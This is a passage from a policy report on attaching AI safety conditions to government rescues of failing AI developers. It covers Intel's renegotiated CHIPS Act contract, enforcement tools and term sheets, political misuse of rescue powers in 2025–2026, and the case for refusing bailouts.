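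- **Taxes and pay.** Companies would give up state and local tax breaks. They could not spend the money on share buybacks, and executives could earn no more than $5 million a year until strong regulation was in place.
- **Labor.** Operators would hire local people directly, pay a living wage, cover at least half of health insurance premiums and stay neutral when workers organize.
- **Disclosure.** Companies would name their owners and lenders, and report energy use, water use and emissions every month.

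The list also includes automatic clawbacks, which let the government take money back after a breach, and independent checks in place of companies' own statements. It has no requirement to test models or report AI incidents.

Its terms would suit the rescue of a data-center owner, which has little control over models anyway. They would compete with safety terms when a developer builds its own data centers or pays their costs through its rent. If round-the-clock renewable power cost $30 more per megawatt-hour, powering a one-gigawatt campus running constantly would cost about $263 million more a year, or roughly $1.0 billion over five years at the discount rate used earlier. That is a third of the $3 billion. Giving up a local tax exemption, like the one proposed for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, could use up much of the rest.

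As in the bank rescues, executives might resist the pay limit more than its cost to the company would suggest. Including it might still be worthwhile if voters would not accept a rescue without it, but the government may have to give up some safety terms in exchange.

Some of AI Now's demands would support safety conditions. The monthly energy records it wants would help inspectors check a developer's computing reports. AI Now also wants limits to apply to a parent company and all its subsidiaries together, which would stop a rescued developer from moving a risky training run to an affiliate the contract doesn't mention.

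### Rivals that the conditions do not bind

A rescue contract binds one company, probably a weak one. If the contract makes that company delay a model's release by two months, customers can switch to a competitor that tests less, in the worst case to the least careful developer. The rescued company then has less money to repay its loan, and the public may be no safer.

Supporters of conditions reply that one company's terms can become the industry's standard. When a developer shows that it can work with outside evaluators in its offices, its rivals find it harder to call the idea impractical. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to accept such evaluators, and Anthropic was the first to do so. Later that month, the companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, though the timing doesn't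 prove that Anthropic's example persuaded them.

Companies' safety frameworks suggest that they copy each other slowly. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting all the best practices from the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies had not adopted the others' better ideas, even though they could read each other's frameworks.

The objection is therefore strongest against long testing periods and pauses, which give rivals time to take customers. It is much weaker against audits, security requirements and incident reports, since few customers will leave a developer for protecting its weights or telling the government about a dangerous failure. Stronger security at one company also has some value whatever its rivals do, because it leaves thieves one fewer set of weights to steal.

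An official could make the most burdensome terms take effect only once the law imposes them on other developers too. That would protect the rescued company from a competitive disadvantage, but give it a reason to lobby against the law. Federal purchasing might be a better way to extend the terms to other developers. OpenAI has proposed that agencies stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. If the government required every developer that sells to it to do the same testing as the rescued company, rivals would have to comply or lose federal customers.

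## Making the conditions last and bite

A safety condition changes a company's behavior only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the burden of complying and managers believe the government will impose that penalty. Managers may doubt that officials would call in a rescued company's loan, so officials need smaller penalties that they would be willing to impose. Some of those penalties have to remain in force after the company repays the loan.

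### Why default is a weak threat

Suppose a rescued developer has borrowed $10 billion under a government guarantee and then skips an outside test that it had promised to allow. If officials declare a default, the lenders can demand full repayment at once, and because the developer doesn't have the money, they collect from the government. If the government later recovers half by selling the developer's assets, penalizing the developer for the skipped test will have cost the government $5 billion.

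Other creditors would probably make things worse. Loan contracts often treat a default on one debt as a default on others. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), its grant contract with the Commerce Department, treated a default on more than $500 million of Intel's other debt as a breach. If a developer's landlords and lenders have similar terms, one declaration of default could make most of its debts due within days. The company the government had just saved would close, and its model weights would be auctioned.

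Managers can work out that officials will declare a default only over a breach so serious that they would rather lose the company. The threat of default therefore deters breaches such as selling model weights to a hostile government, but not filing an incident report late.

### What the other tools can do

| Tool | What it lets the government do | After the company repays |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant | Demand a correction, seek a court order or declare a default | Usually ends |
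| Staged release | Hold back the next payment | Ends |
| Higher fee | Charge more for the guarantee after a breach | Ends |
| Clawback | Take back money already paid | Continues if it has its own end date |
| Warrant | Buy shares at a fixed price, sometimes only after a named event | Continues until it expires |
| Golden share | Veto named decisions, whatever the size of the share | Continues |
| Independent monitor | Find out whether the company complies | Continues if the contract still gives access |
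| Statute | Fine or sue the company, whatever the contract says | Continues until Congress changes it |

Covenants are more useful when the contract lists several responses to a breach. Commerce could add new conditions, suspend payments, recover money, reject Intel's future applications or require Intel to follow a correction plan. For some duties, including reporting and whistleblower protection, it could also ask a court to order compliance without proving a financial loss. This remedy would suit AI safety reports, because a missing report may cause the government no measurable loss.

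But Intel could freeze most of these penalties for up to 180 days by formally disputing a breach, though Commerce could still withhold payments in some cases. A developer that skipped a test to release a model three months early would get the full benefit before a 180-day freeze ended.

A golden share works best against a decision that needs formal approval. The federal government took one when it let Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, as Fortune (2025) reported. In an AI rescue, a golden share could block a sale of the developer or a transfer of its weights. It helps much less when the company fails to run a test.

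A monitor cannot punish anyone, but the other tools depend on its evidence. The automatic clawbacks that the AI Now Institute wants would be proportionate to the breach and would prevent officials from backing down. They work better for a clear breach, such as putting a model on sale before the testers report, than for a dispute over whether the tests were thorough enough.

### How Intel's conditions disappeared

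In November 2024 Commerce awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion under the CHIPS Act for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Intel was struggling, but the award was an industrial subsidy, not a rescue in Block's sense. It is relevant here because the contract contained many of the tools in the table, and the government gave up most of them within a year.

The government was to pay in stages as Intel reached milestones such as installing equipment, producing wafers and winning outside customers, according to Tech Monitor. If a project missed its final deadline, the Commerce Department could recover money. Intel also had to share profits above a threshold from the Arizona, New Mexico and Ohio projects. The contract capped those payments at 75 percent of the government's contribution to each project, or about $4.5 billion in total.

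In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, then met him on August 11. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents about the talks that followed. A Commerce lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusing would have consequences he could not predict. According to its minutes, the board found the proposed economic terms unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later.

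Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 22, the government would pay $8.87 billion, made up of $5.7 billion still due under the 2024 contract and $3.2 billion for the separate Secure Enclave program. In return it would get up to 433.3 million shares, which Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) put at 9.9 percent of the company. Trump said the country had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. The government had already promised Intel the money, but most of it depended on work that Intel had not finished.

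The government's shares in Intel give it little say over the company. It must vote with Intel's board, except on matters such as a proposal that would damage the company's relationship with the government. According to an Intel press release, the government has no board seat and no special right to information.

Five days later, Intel and Commerce rewrote the 2024 contract. The new text, included in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 27, removed the payment milestones, the profit sharing, the reporting requirements and most of the covenants. Intel received the whole $5.7 billion after certifying that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects.

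The clawback for unfinished projects remained in the contract but had no practical effect. The new definition counts every project as complete once Intel's total spending on all of them reaches the maximum award. Intel had just certified that same amount, $7.865 billion, so a half-built factory could count as complete. The 2024 contract had required officials to follow a procedure for notifying Congress before they moved a project's clawback deadline. The amendment kept the deadlines but changed what Intel had to do to meet them.

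In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Warren objected that the government had given Intel the money "with no meaningful strings attached". Intel had agreed to generally refrain from share buybacks for five years, but the surviving term bans only buybacks that use CHIPS Act money. Intel can comply by spending the federal money on equipment and its other cash on buybacks.

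Warren was mostly right about Intel's conduct, but the financial terms may have improved. Shares worth $11 billion are probably more valuable than a profit share that was capped at $4.5 billion and might have paid nothing. In effect, officials gave up influence over what Intel builds in exchange for a larger stake in its success. The same trade in an AI rescue could leave taxpayers richer but remove every safety duty.

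The two sides could do this because the contract let them change almost any term by written agreement, without anyone else's consent. Intel wanted its money sooner, and the administration wanted shares. In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued to challenge the stake as illegal, and Commerce moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on December 10.

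An article from the Council on Foreign Relations counts about 30 federal deals with companies and welcomes the suit because Congress has not pushed back. But Paisner is suing over harm to Intel and its owners, who benefited when the public conditions were removed, so he has little reason to ask a court to restore them.

### The clawbacks that survived

Intel said in a press release that the clawbacks on $2.2 billion it had already received would be eliminated. Two of them remained because the CHIPS Act required them. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) explains how they work. One bars a recipient from expanding most chip production in countries such as China for ten years after the award. The other, the technology clawback, bars joint research and licensing with certain foreign organizations when the work involves sensitive technology.

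Under the technology clawback, Commerce can demand information within three business days and suspend payments after an initial finding. The company has 14 days to object, and Commerce must decide within 45 days of its initial finding. If it confirms a violation, the rule requires it to recover the full award, and the company owes interest from that date.

Officials could not cancel these duties by amending one company's contract. Commerce would normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments before weakening the rule, and weakening some of the limits would take an act of Congress.

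AI Now calls the technology clawback a strong example, but officials may hesitate to find a violation because recovering a whole award over one licensing deal could hurt a fragile company almost as much as a default. The clawback also has no waiver for the recipient itself like the one for the ban on foreign expansion. Under that ban, officials can waive recovery if the company signs and keeps an agreement that reduces the security risk.

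The other weakness is how long the duty lasts. NIST first proposed ten years, but companies questioned its authority to set that period. The final rule made the duty last for the term of each award, as defined in the contract. A safety rule for AI companies should state its own end date.

### A term sheet for a $20 billion loan

Suppose the government guarantees $20 billion of five-year loans to a developer and releases the money in stages, as it did for Chrysler. The developer accepts some of the safety duties described in the previous section. It then finds that skipping an outside test would let it release a model three months earlier and earn an extra $1 billion.

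Raising the guarantee fee by half a percentage point would cost the developer $100 million a year on the full $20 billion, or $500 million over five years. The developer would still profit from skipping the test. The increase would have to be about 1.3 points for the full five years to cancel the gain, but the developer could stop paying the higher fee sooner by repaying the debt.

Withholding the next $5 billion in guaranteed loans may work, depending on the developer's alternatives. If it could borrow the money privately, but at 14 percent instead of the guaranteed 6 percent, losing that part of the guarantee would cost it $400 million a year, or about $1.5 billion in present value over five years. That is enough to deter it from breaking the conditions. A three-month delay would cost it about $100 million, too little to deter it.

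If the developer couldn't borrow elsewhere and needed the $5 billion for wages, even a short delay in receiving it might force the developer to close. Officials would then face the same problem as with a default. They should schedule the payments so that the developer always has enough cash to survive losing one.

To deter a breach, the penalty must exceed the company's gain divided by the chance of detection. If a monitor catches only half of all breaches, deterring one worth $1 billion to the company takes a penalty of more than $2 billion. Skipping a test before a public release is hard to hide, so a $1.5 billion penalty is probably enough to deter that breach for the same gain.

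After the fourth payment, the government has nothing left to withhold, so the contract also needs a penalty that doesn't depend on future payments. One option is modeled on the Intel deal. Intel put 158.7 million shares into escrow, where a third party holds them until the government makes its Secure Enclave payments. A developer could put shares in escrow at signing and forfeit some after each confirmed breach.

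Intel also gave the government a warrant to buy up to 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which the government can use only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business (its chip factories) falls below 51 percent within five years. If Intel's shares were trading at $30, using the warrant would transfer about $2.4 billion from the other shareholders to the government. At $15, the warrant would be worthless. A rescued company's shares may fall a long way, so a warrant meant as a penalty should have an exercise price close to zero.

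Shares are a more believable penalty than default because the government gains by taking them and the company keeps its cash. A term sheet using these tools might look like this:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Money | $5 billion at signing, then $5 billion after 6, 12 and 18 months |
| Before each later payment | An independent monitor confirms in writing that the developer has kept its safety duties |
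| Late report | A daily fine that rises each week |
| Skipped test | The developer withdraws the model until testers finish, and loses the next $5 billion |
| Skipped test after the last payment | The developer withdraws the model and forfeits $1.5 billion of escrowed shares |
| Hidden breach | The developer also forfeits its remaining escrowed shares and replaces the managers responsible |
| Default | Only for missed loan payments, fraud or an illegal transfer of weights |
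| Disputes | Penalties may wait for a decision, but the model stays off the market |
| End of safety duties | Five years after signing, whether or not the developer has repaid |

Withdrawing the model may matter more than any of the fines, because it removes most of the reason for skipping the test.

### What happens if the developer repays after 14 months

By month 14 the developer has received three payments, or $15 billion. Its revenue recovers, it sells new shares and it repays everything. Suppose it releases a new model every four months. If its duties last five years regardless of repayment, outside testers examine all 15 models released in that time. If the duties end at repayment, testers examine only the first three, and the developer can release the other 12 without outside testing.

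At $300 million a year, the safety duties would cost the developer $350 million over 14 months but about $1.1 billion in present value over five years. Requiring the longer period would leave officials with less bargaining power for other terms. But duties that end at repayment encourage a company to repay early, as the pay limits did with some banks. With five-year duties, repaying early would not reduce the developer's safety costs.

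Intel's 2024 contract let it settle many serious breaches by returning the money, unless it had deliberately caused the breach in order to use that right. Under similar terms, a developer with a very profitable model nearly ready might repay the money to skip the model's safety test. A rescue contract should close this loophole by stating that repayment ends the loan terms but leaves the safety duties in force.

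The government will have no payments to withhold by then, so it will need the escrowed shares, the golden share or a court order to enforce the conditions. Congress could also write the five-year duties into the rescue law and let a safety agency fine the developer for breaking them. The lending agency and the company could not then cancel the duties between themselves, as Commerce and Intel did with most of theirs. A later Congress could still repeal the law, and a reluctant agency might not enforce it.

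### Clauses for subsidiaries, buyers and models

A contract normally binds only those who sign it, so a developer could avoid the safety conditions by training its next model in another company, selling the business or transferring the weights. Three clauses would prevent most of this.

The first deals with related companies: *These duties apply to the developer, to any company that controls it or that it controls, and to any company under the same control.* NIST's rule uses a similar definition for the technology clawback. Its limit on foreign expansion covers a narrower group, using a tax-law test of 80 percent ownership. The draft rule had used 50 percent, a change the law firm Crowell & Moring noted at the time. Under an 80 percent test, a developer could avoid the duties by training a risky model in a venture it owned 70 percent of.

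Another clause covers a sale: *The developer may not merge, or sell its model business, until the buyer has signed these duties.* Intel's 2024 contract similarly required any buyer of Intel's main chip-design business to promise to get at least 60 percent of its most advanced chips from Intel's factories. The 2025 amendment deleted that requirement. A bankruptcy court might also free a buyer from a contract it never signed, so the rescue law should explicitly cover buyers.

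A model's weights need their own clause because a developer can transfer them without selling a company: *No one may sell, license or give away the weights of a covered model unless the recipient accepts these duties. A covered model includes any model made by further training, combining or compressing it.* Without the second sentence, a recipient could train the model for another day and call it a new one. Ordinary customers would have nothing to sign, because they use the model without receiving its weights. Publishing the weights would break this clause, so officials who want to allow publication after testing would have to add an exception.

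### A checklist for reading a rescue agreement

- Read the definitions before the promises. Does "complete" or "compliant" describe work the company has done, or only money it has spent?
- Who decides that the company has kept a duty? A certificate from its own finance chief is weak evidence.
- Pick the breach that would earn the company the most. Is there a penalty larger than that profit that the government could impose without closing the company?
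- How much money or stock can the government still withhold after the last payment?
- Can the company keep selling a model while it disputes a breach?
- Which duties end when it repays?
- Can the company and the lending agency change the safety terms alone, and must they publish the changes?
- Do the duties also bind affiliates, buyers and anyone who receives the weights?

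## Keeping a rescue from serving politics or power

The vetoes and penalties that make safety conditions enforceable would also let a president reward or threaten an AI company for reasons unrelated to safety. A rescue could go wrong politically in four ways:

- Officials could use its terms to gain control over surveillance, weapons or speech.
- They could favor friendly companies and punish critics.
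- A government that owned shares could regulate gently to protect their value.
- A rescue could merge rivals and leave AI in fewer hands.

No government rescued a distressed AI company in 2025 or 2026, but US officials used similar powers over healthy ones.

### Gaining control over surveillance, weapons or speech

Some safety conditions give officials the means to misuse a model. Testers might receive a version without safeguards, which an agency could also use for cyberattacks. An official with the right to delay a release could hold a model back until it gave answers the government liked.

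The closest real case is a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In July 2025, Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That fall, the department told it to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that its Claude models were not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

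Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. It could afford to lose a contract worth at most about $100 million a year, but a developer that needed a $20 billion guarantee to survive would have found it much harder to refuse. "All lawful uses" is also a broad phrase, because it includes anything that Congress has not yet prohibited. In a rescue contract, the phrase could remove every limit a developer had set for itself. Terms on what a model may output would be easier to challenge in court, because of the First Amendment limits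 discussed earlier.

### Punishing critics

A company that needs cash within weeks can't wait for a judge to decide whether an official's stated reason is the real one. Its executives may also stop criticizing the government even if no official threatens them.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers later argued that the government could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for criticism, though she said Hegseth's department was free to choose another vendor.

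A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court will probably rehear the case, Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

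The courts have not settled whether the government acted lawfully overall. But Anthropic waited six months for the August ruling, and a developer with two months of cash would have gone bankrupt before it came.

### The withdrawn and delayed models of June 2026

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day. The administration said it feared hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the order gave no details. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

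The government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to let officials test future models before release.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government approved, citing security concerns, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but described the step as voluntary and said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". It released the model widely on July 9, after government testing. Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth", Fortune (2026) reported. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green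 light, but a White House official said "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

Officials restricted the strongest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks and gave similar reasons, which fits a real security concern. Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request, a difference that could look like punishment for a critic and leniency for a friend. But Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which might explain why the government turned to an order.

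The timing of OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake is just as hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* pointed out that news of the talks came six days after OpenAI delayed the model. Altman had first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, long before the delay, and nothing public shows that either event influenced the other.

Outsiders can't check any of this because the government published no criteria for its decisions and offered no way to appeal. Critics quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) call the result an informal licensing system. A rescue whose terms depended on an official's private judgment would have the same problem.

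### Favoring friends: the return of Nvidia's chief executive

Suppose the chief executive of a large AI chip company resigns after reports of personal misconduct that raise national security concerns. Five days later, the board's chair tells investors that the company does not intend to bring the executive back. Six days after that, the board reinstates the executive.

Trump had publicly urged the board to do so hours before it voted. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he then told CNBC he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them", and that the White House said he was "totally involved". Semafor reported that he had dialed into the board meeting, but Trump said only that he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*).

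Nvidia said its directors voted unanimously after meetings with Huang satisfied them about his candor. It said they relied on "input from senior levels" of the government to conclude that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort.

In *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Trump also told the *Wall Street Journal* he had assured the board that his administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang. The SEC was investigating the company at the time.

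Relief from law enforcement resembles the covert help Block described, though this was not a bailout in her sense because Nvidia was highly profitable. Here the relief came with a condition about who would run the company. The assurance may not have been decisive, since some directors already wanted Huang back and the falling share price gave the others a reason to agree.

Nvidia's shares rose 34 percent on the day he returned. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the earlier slide in its shares had helped wipe out the Nasdaq's gains for the year. The slide gave Trump a public reason to intervene, since many households own these shares through their retirement savings. He also had a private interest, because he held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. The White House says outside advisers manage his investments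 without his direction, and his financial disclosures contain no evidence to the contrary. When CNBC asked whether the market's fall had influenced him, he answered "probably so" but said the long term mattered more.

### Profiting from what the government regulates

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when a safety rule lowers the share price, but it can have the same conflict of interest without owning shares. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The government therefore collects money from these sales while also deciding whether they endanger national security.

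The evidence on whether ownership makes regulators lenient is mixed. Officials delayed GPT-5.6 while discussing a stake in OpenAI, but the government did not yet own a stake that could lose value. At Intel, officials dropped most of the public conditions when the government took shares.

A golden share avoids the financial conflict because its holder gets a veto instead of a large share of the profits. But a veto can still be used for political ends. The administration's veto at U.S. Steel covers decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing plants, and the company's charter gives it to Trump by name, or to someone he designates, while he is president. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected. That may have been good for the plant's workers, but a president could use a similar veto over an AI developer's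 new models for any purpose, unless the contract limited it to stated safety reasons.

### Leaving AI in fewer hands

Officials in a hurry often want a healthy rival to take over a failing company, because the rival has cash, staff and customers. In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse over a weekend, with public guarantees and no shareholder vote. The deal left Switzerland with one global bank instead of two. No government has yet merged AI developers this way, but hyperscalers would be obvious buyers.

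Competition regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. In a hypothetical market, four developers hold shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, which gives a score of 3,000, and then the smallest developer fails.

| What happens to the smallest developer | Remaining shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It survives with government help | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
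| The developer with 20 percent buys it | 40, 30, 30 | 3,400 |
| It closes and its customers spread out in proportion | 44, 33, 22 | About 3,580 |
| The market leader buys it | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 |

A rescue can preserve competition. Even a merger, if the buyer is small, can leave the market less concentrated than a closure would. The danger is a sale to the market leader, which can probably pay the most and close the deal fastest. Having fewer developers would also make political control easier, since a president would have fewer boards to persuade.

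### The case for government terms

Governments have attached terms to public money in most of the rescues described so far, and voters can remove the officials who set those terms. Hegseth's argument also has some force, because a military that depends on a supplier can't easily let the supplier's executives decide which lawful operations to allow. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

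Private companies that control powerful AI are also hard to hold to account. The public did not elect Anthropic's founders, who can outvote its other shareholders and could abandon their limits on surveillance at any time. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that public ownership would let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that a government-owned AI would watch citizens and enforce official opinions. Ma (2026) reports both views in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

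Sanders and Sacks both worry about power that nobody can check, and each has a point. How the government sets its terms matters a great deal. Even if a company dislikes them, terms that Congress debates and publishes have much stronger democratic legitimacy than an official's private demand to a company that can't refuse.

### Which safeguards a determined president could get round

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | How a president could get round it |
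|---|---|---|
| Terms fixed in law | New demands on a desperate company | Decline to enforce the terms |
| Same terms for all | A better deal for a friend | Time the offer to suit one company |
| Independent board | Rescue decisions by the White House | Dismiss members or leave seats empty |
| Published contracts | Secret terms | Make spoken promises |
| Inspector general | Hidden abuse | Dismiss the inspector |
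| Non-voting shares | Control through shareholder votes | Press the directors in private |
| Sale date | Lasting ownership | Sell early to an ally |
| Ban on terms about viewpoints or use against citizens | Censorship and surveillance | Ask informally, or use another law |

An independent board and an inspector general are the easiest safeguards to evade, because both depend on people the president may be able to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued.

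GAO is better protected, because the president alone can't dismiss its head. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so GAO could audit a rescue but not run it. The rescue law should give GAO the power to subpoena the company's records, which it lacked in the Lockheed rescue.

Trump gave Nvidia his assurance in conversation, so publishing the contract would not have revealed it. Congress could declare unwritten promises void and require officials to disclose their contacts with a rescued company's directors. A president could still make such promises, but careful directors would be less likely to rely on them. Non-voting shares would not have helped either, because Trump needed no government votes to influence Nvidia's board, and such shares still leave the government with a financial conflict of interest. A deadline for selling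 the shares would eventually end that conflict, and requiring a public auction would make it harder to sell them cheaply to an ally.

If a rescue offers every company the same terms, they must be light enough for healthy companies to accept, as the bank rescues showed. Congress could instead set a formula that gives similar terms to companies in similar financial trouble. It should not leave the formula to an agency, because agency rules can change with elections. For example, in 2023 regulators tightened the criteria for deciding which financial firms endanger the whole system, then proposed a partial reversal in 2026 (Mehta, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, 2026).

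The strongest protection is probably to fix the rescue terms in law, because a court can enforce them against the president. The law should also ban terms about an AI's viewpoints or its use against citizens. The ban should name mass surveillance explicitly, since a promise to obey existing law would still allow "all lawful uses", which may include some mass surveillance. A rescued company may be too frightened to sue, so Congress could also let employees and rival applicants sue if officials punish them or deny them equal terms. Ordinary citizens would often struggle to show the personal harm that federal courts require.

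If a rescue is paid in stages, a president could withhold the next payment from a critic or release it to a friend who had broken the rules. The law could require the Treasury to pay if the independent monitor certifies compliance, and forbid it to pay otherwise. The president would then have an incentive to pressure the monitor, so the contract should name the monitor at signing and require a court to approve any replacement.

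These safeguards would not limit powers the president holds outside the rescue, such as export controls and military purchasing. Congress would have to limit those separately. Published criteria for using these powers, and a quick appeal, would protect companies whether or not they had taken public money. Without these protections, a rescued developer that refused an improper demand might keep its loan but lose the right to serve foreign customers.

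## Deciding whether to offer a conditional rescue at all

Even a well-drafted rescue may be a mistake, because lenders who expect one may finance faster and riskier AI development years before any company accepts a safety condition. Critics therefore want the government to rule out rescues in advance, and many also doubt that AI companies are worth saving.

### The argument for refusing

The Open Markets Institute rejects the main arguments it expects the industry to make for a rescue:

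- **AI companies are not banks.** They don't hold the money people use to pay bills, so a bankruptcy court can spend months on one without freezing other people's accounts.
- **They employ few people.** Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than GM alone had in 2008. OpenAI has about 4,000.
- **Their technology is not strategically important.** In the institute's view, chatbots and similar systems make too many errors for military use and have not raised productivity.
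- **A rescue might not last.** AI chips lose their value within a few years, so the industry could soon need more money. After the September 2001 attacks the government rescued the airlines, and nearly every large one later went bankrupt or sold itself to avoid bankruptcy.

The institute would leave failing companies to the bankruptcy courts and stop the technology giants from buying them cheaply. Public money would go to workers, retirees, electricity customers and insurance policyholders.

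The Revolving Door Project wants Democrats to rule out a rescue before anyone asks for one. Its director, Jeff Hauser, said the answer to any request should be "not one dollar more", according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges Democrats to rule out any federal bailout of AI industry* (2026). In The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis argue that the 2008 bank rescue hurt Democrats even though President Bush signed it, and cite a poll in which 47 percent of people wrongly thought it began under President Obama. They oppose buying shares in AI companies as well as lending to them.

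Some people who worry about dangerous AI also prefer refusing rescues. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, endorsed the House resolution against them, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). Thirteen Democrats sponsored the resolution. Greg Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, Luckey reports. His co-sponsor Maxine Waters will probably chair the House committee that oversees finance, according to Manríquez's *‘Let Them Fail’* (2026).

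### Whether the premises hold in late 2026

The point about jobs is sound. The point about banks is right for a developer that fails alone, but supporters of refusal disagree about what a wider crash would do. Casar's resolution describes a possible collapse that would do as much damage as the 2008 crisis. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis think one failure could cause a cash shortage across the industry, because AI companies finance one another. The Open Markets Institute itself expects trouble at utilities, insurers and pension funds.

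The fall in AI shares has led to no public request for a rescue, which fits the institute's view, but a wave of loan defaults would test that view harder. The evidence so far supports refusing to rescue a developer. The resolution also opposes emergency loans to the industry's lenders, but the evidence gives much less support for refusing those.

The institute's early 2026 claim that AI systems tend to fail at even moderately complex tasks is out of date. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. In October 2025, the best agent matched or beat a human professional on 2.5 percent of them. Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's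 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Defense Department also threatened to use emergency powers to get Claude without restrictions, which suggests that it considered Claude important.

The institute's argument about profits has stronger support. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. A developer could build a very capable model and still be unable to repay its debts.

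If AI models are more powerful than estimated, the cases for and against a rescue are both stronger. It matters more who ends up owning the models after a bankruptcy, but it also matters more if the hope of a rescue leads companies to build them too quickly.

### How an expected rescue could increase the danger

The safety version of the moral hazard argument has five steps:

1. Lenders come to believe that the government will cover some of their losses.
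2. They charge AI companies less interest and lend them more.
3. The companies build data centers sooner.
4. Developers use the extra computing power to train stronger models sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to test and control them.
5. Safety conditions begin only later, if a company runs out of money and signs a rescue agreement.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in 2025 that a backstop could "really drop the cost of the financing" and increase how much a company can borrow against its own money, The American Prospect reported. Suppose a company has $10 billion of its own. If lenders will finance 60 percent of a project, it can build $25 billion worth of data centers. If the hope of a rescue persuades them to finance 80 percent, it can build $50 billion worth, even though the government has spent nothing and the company has agreed to no conditions.

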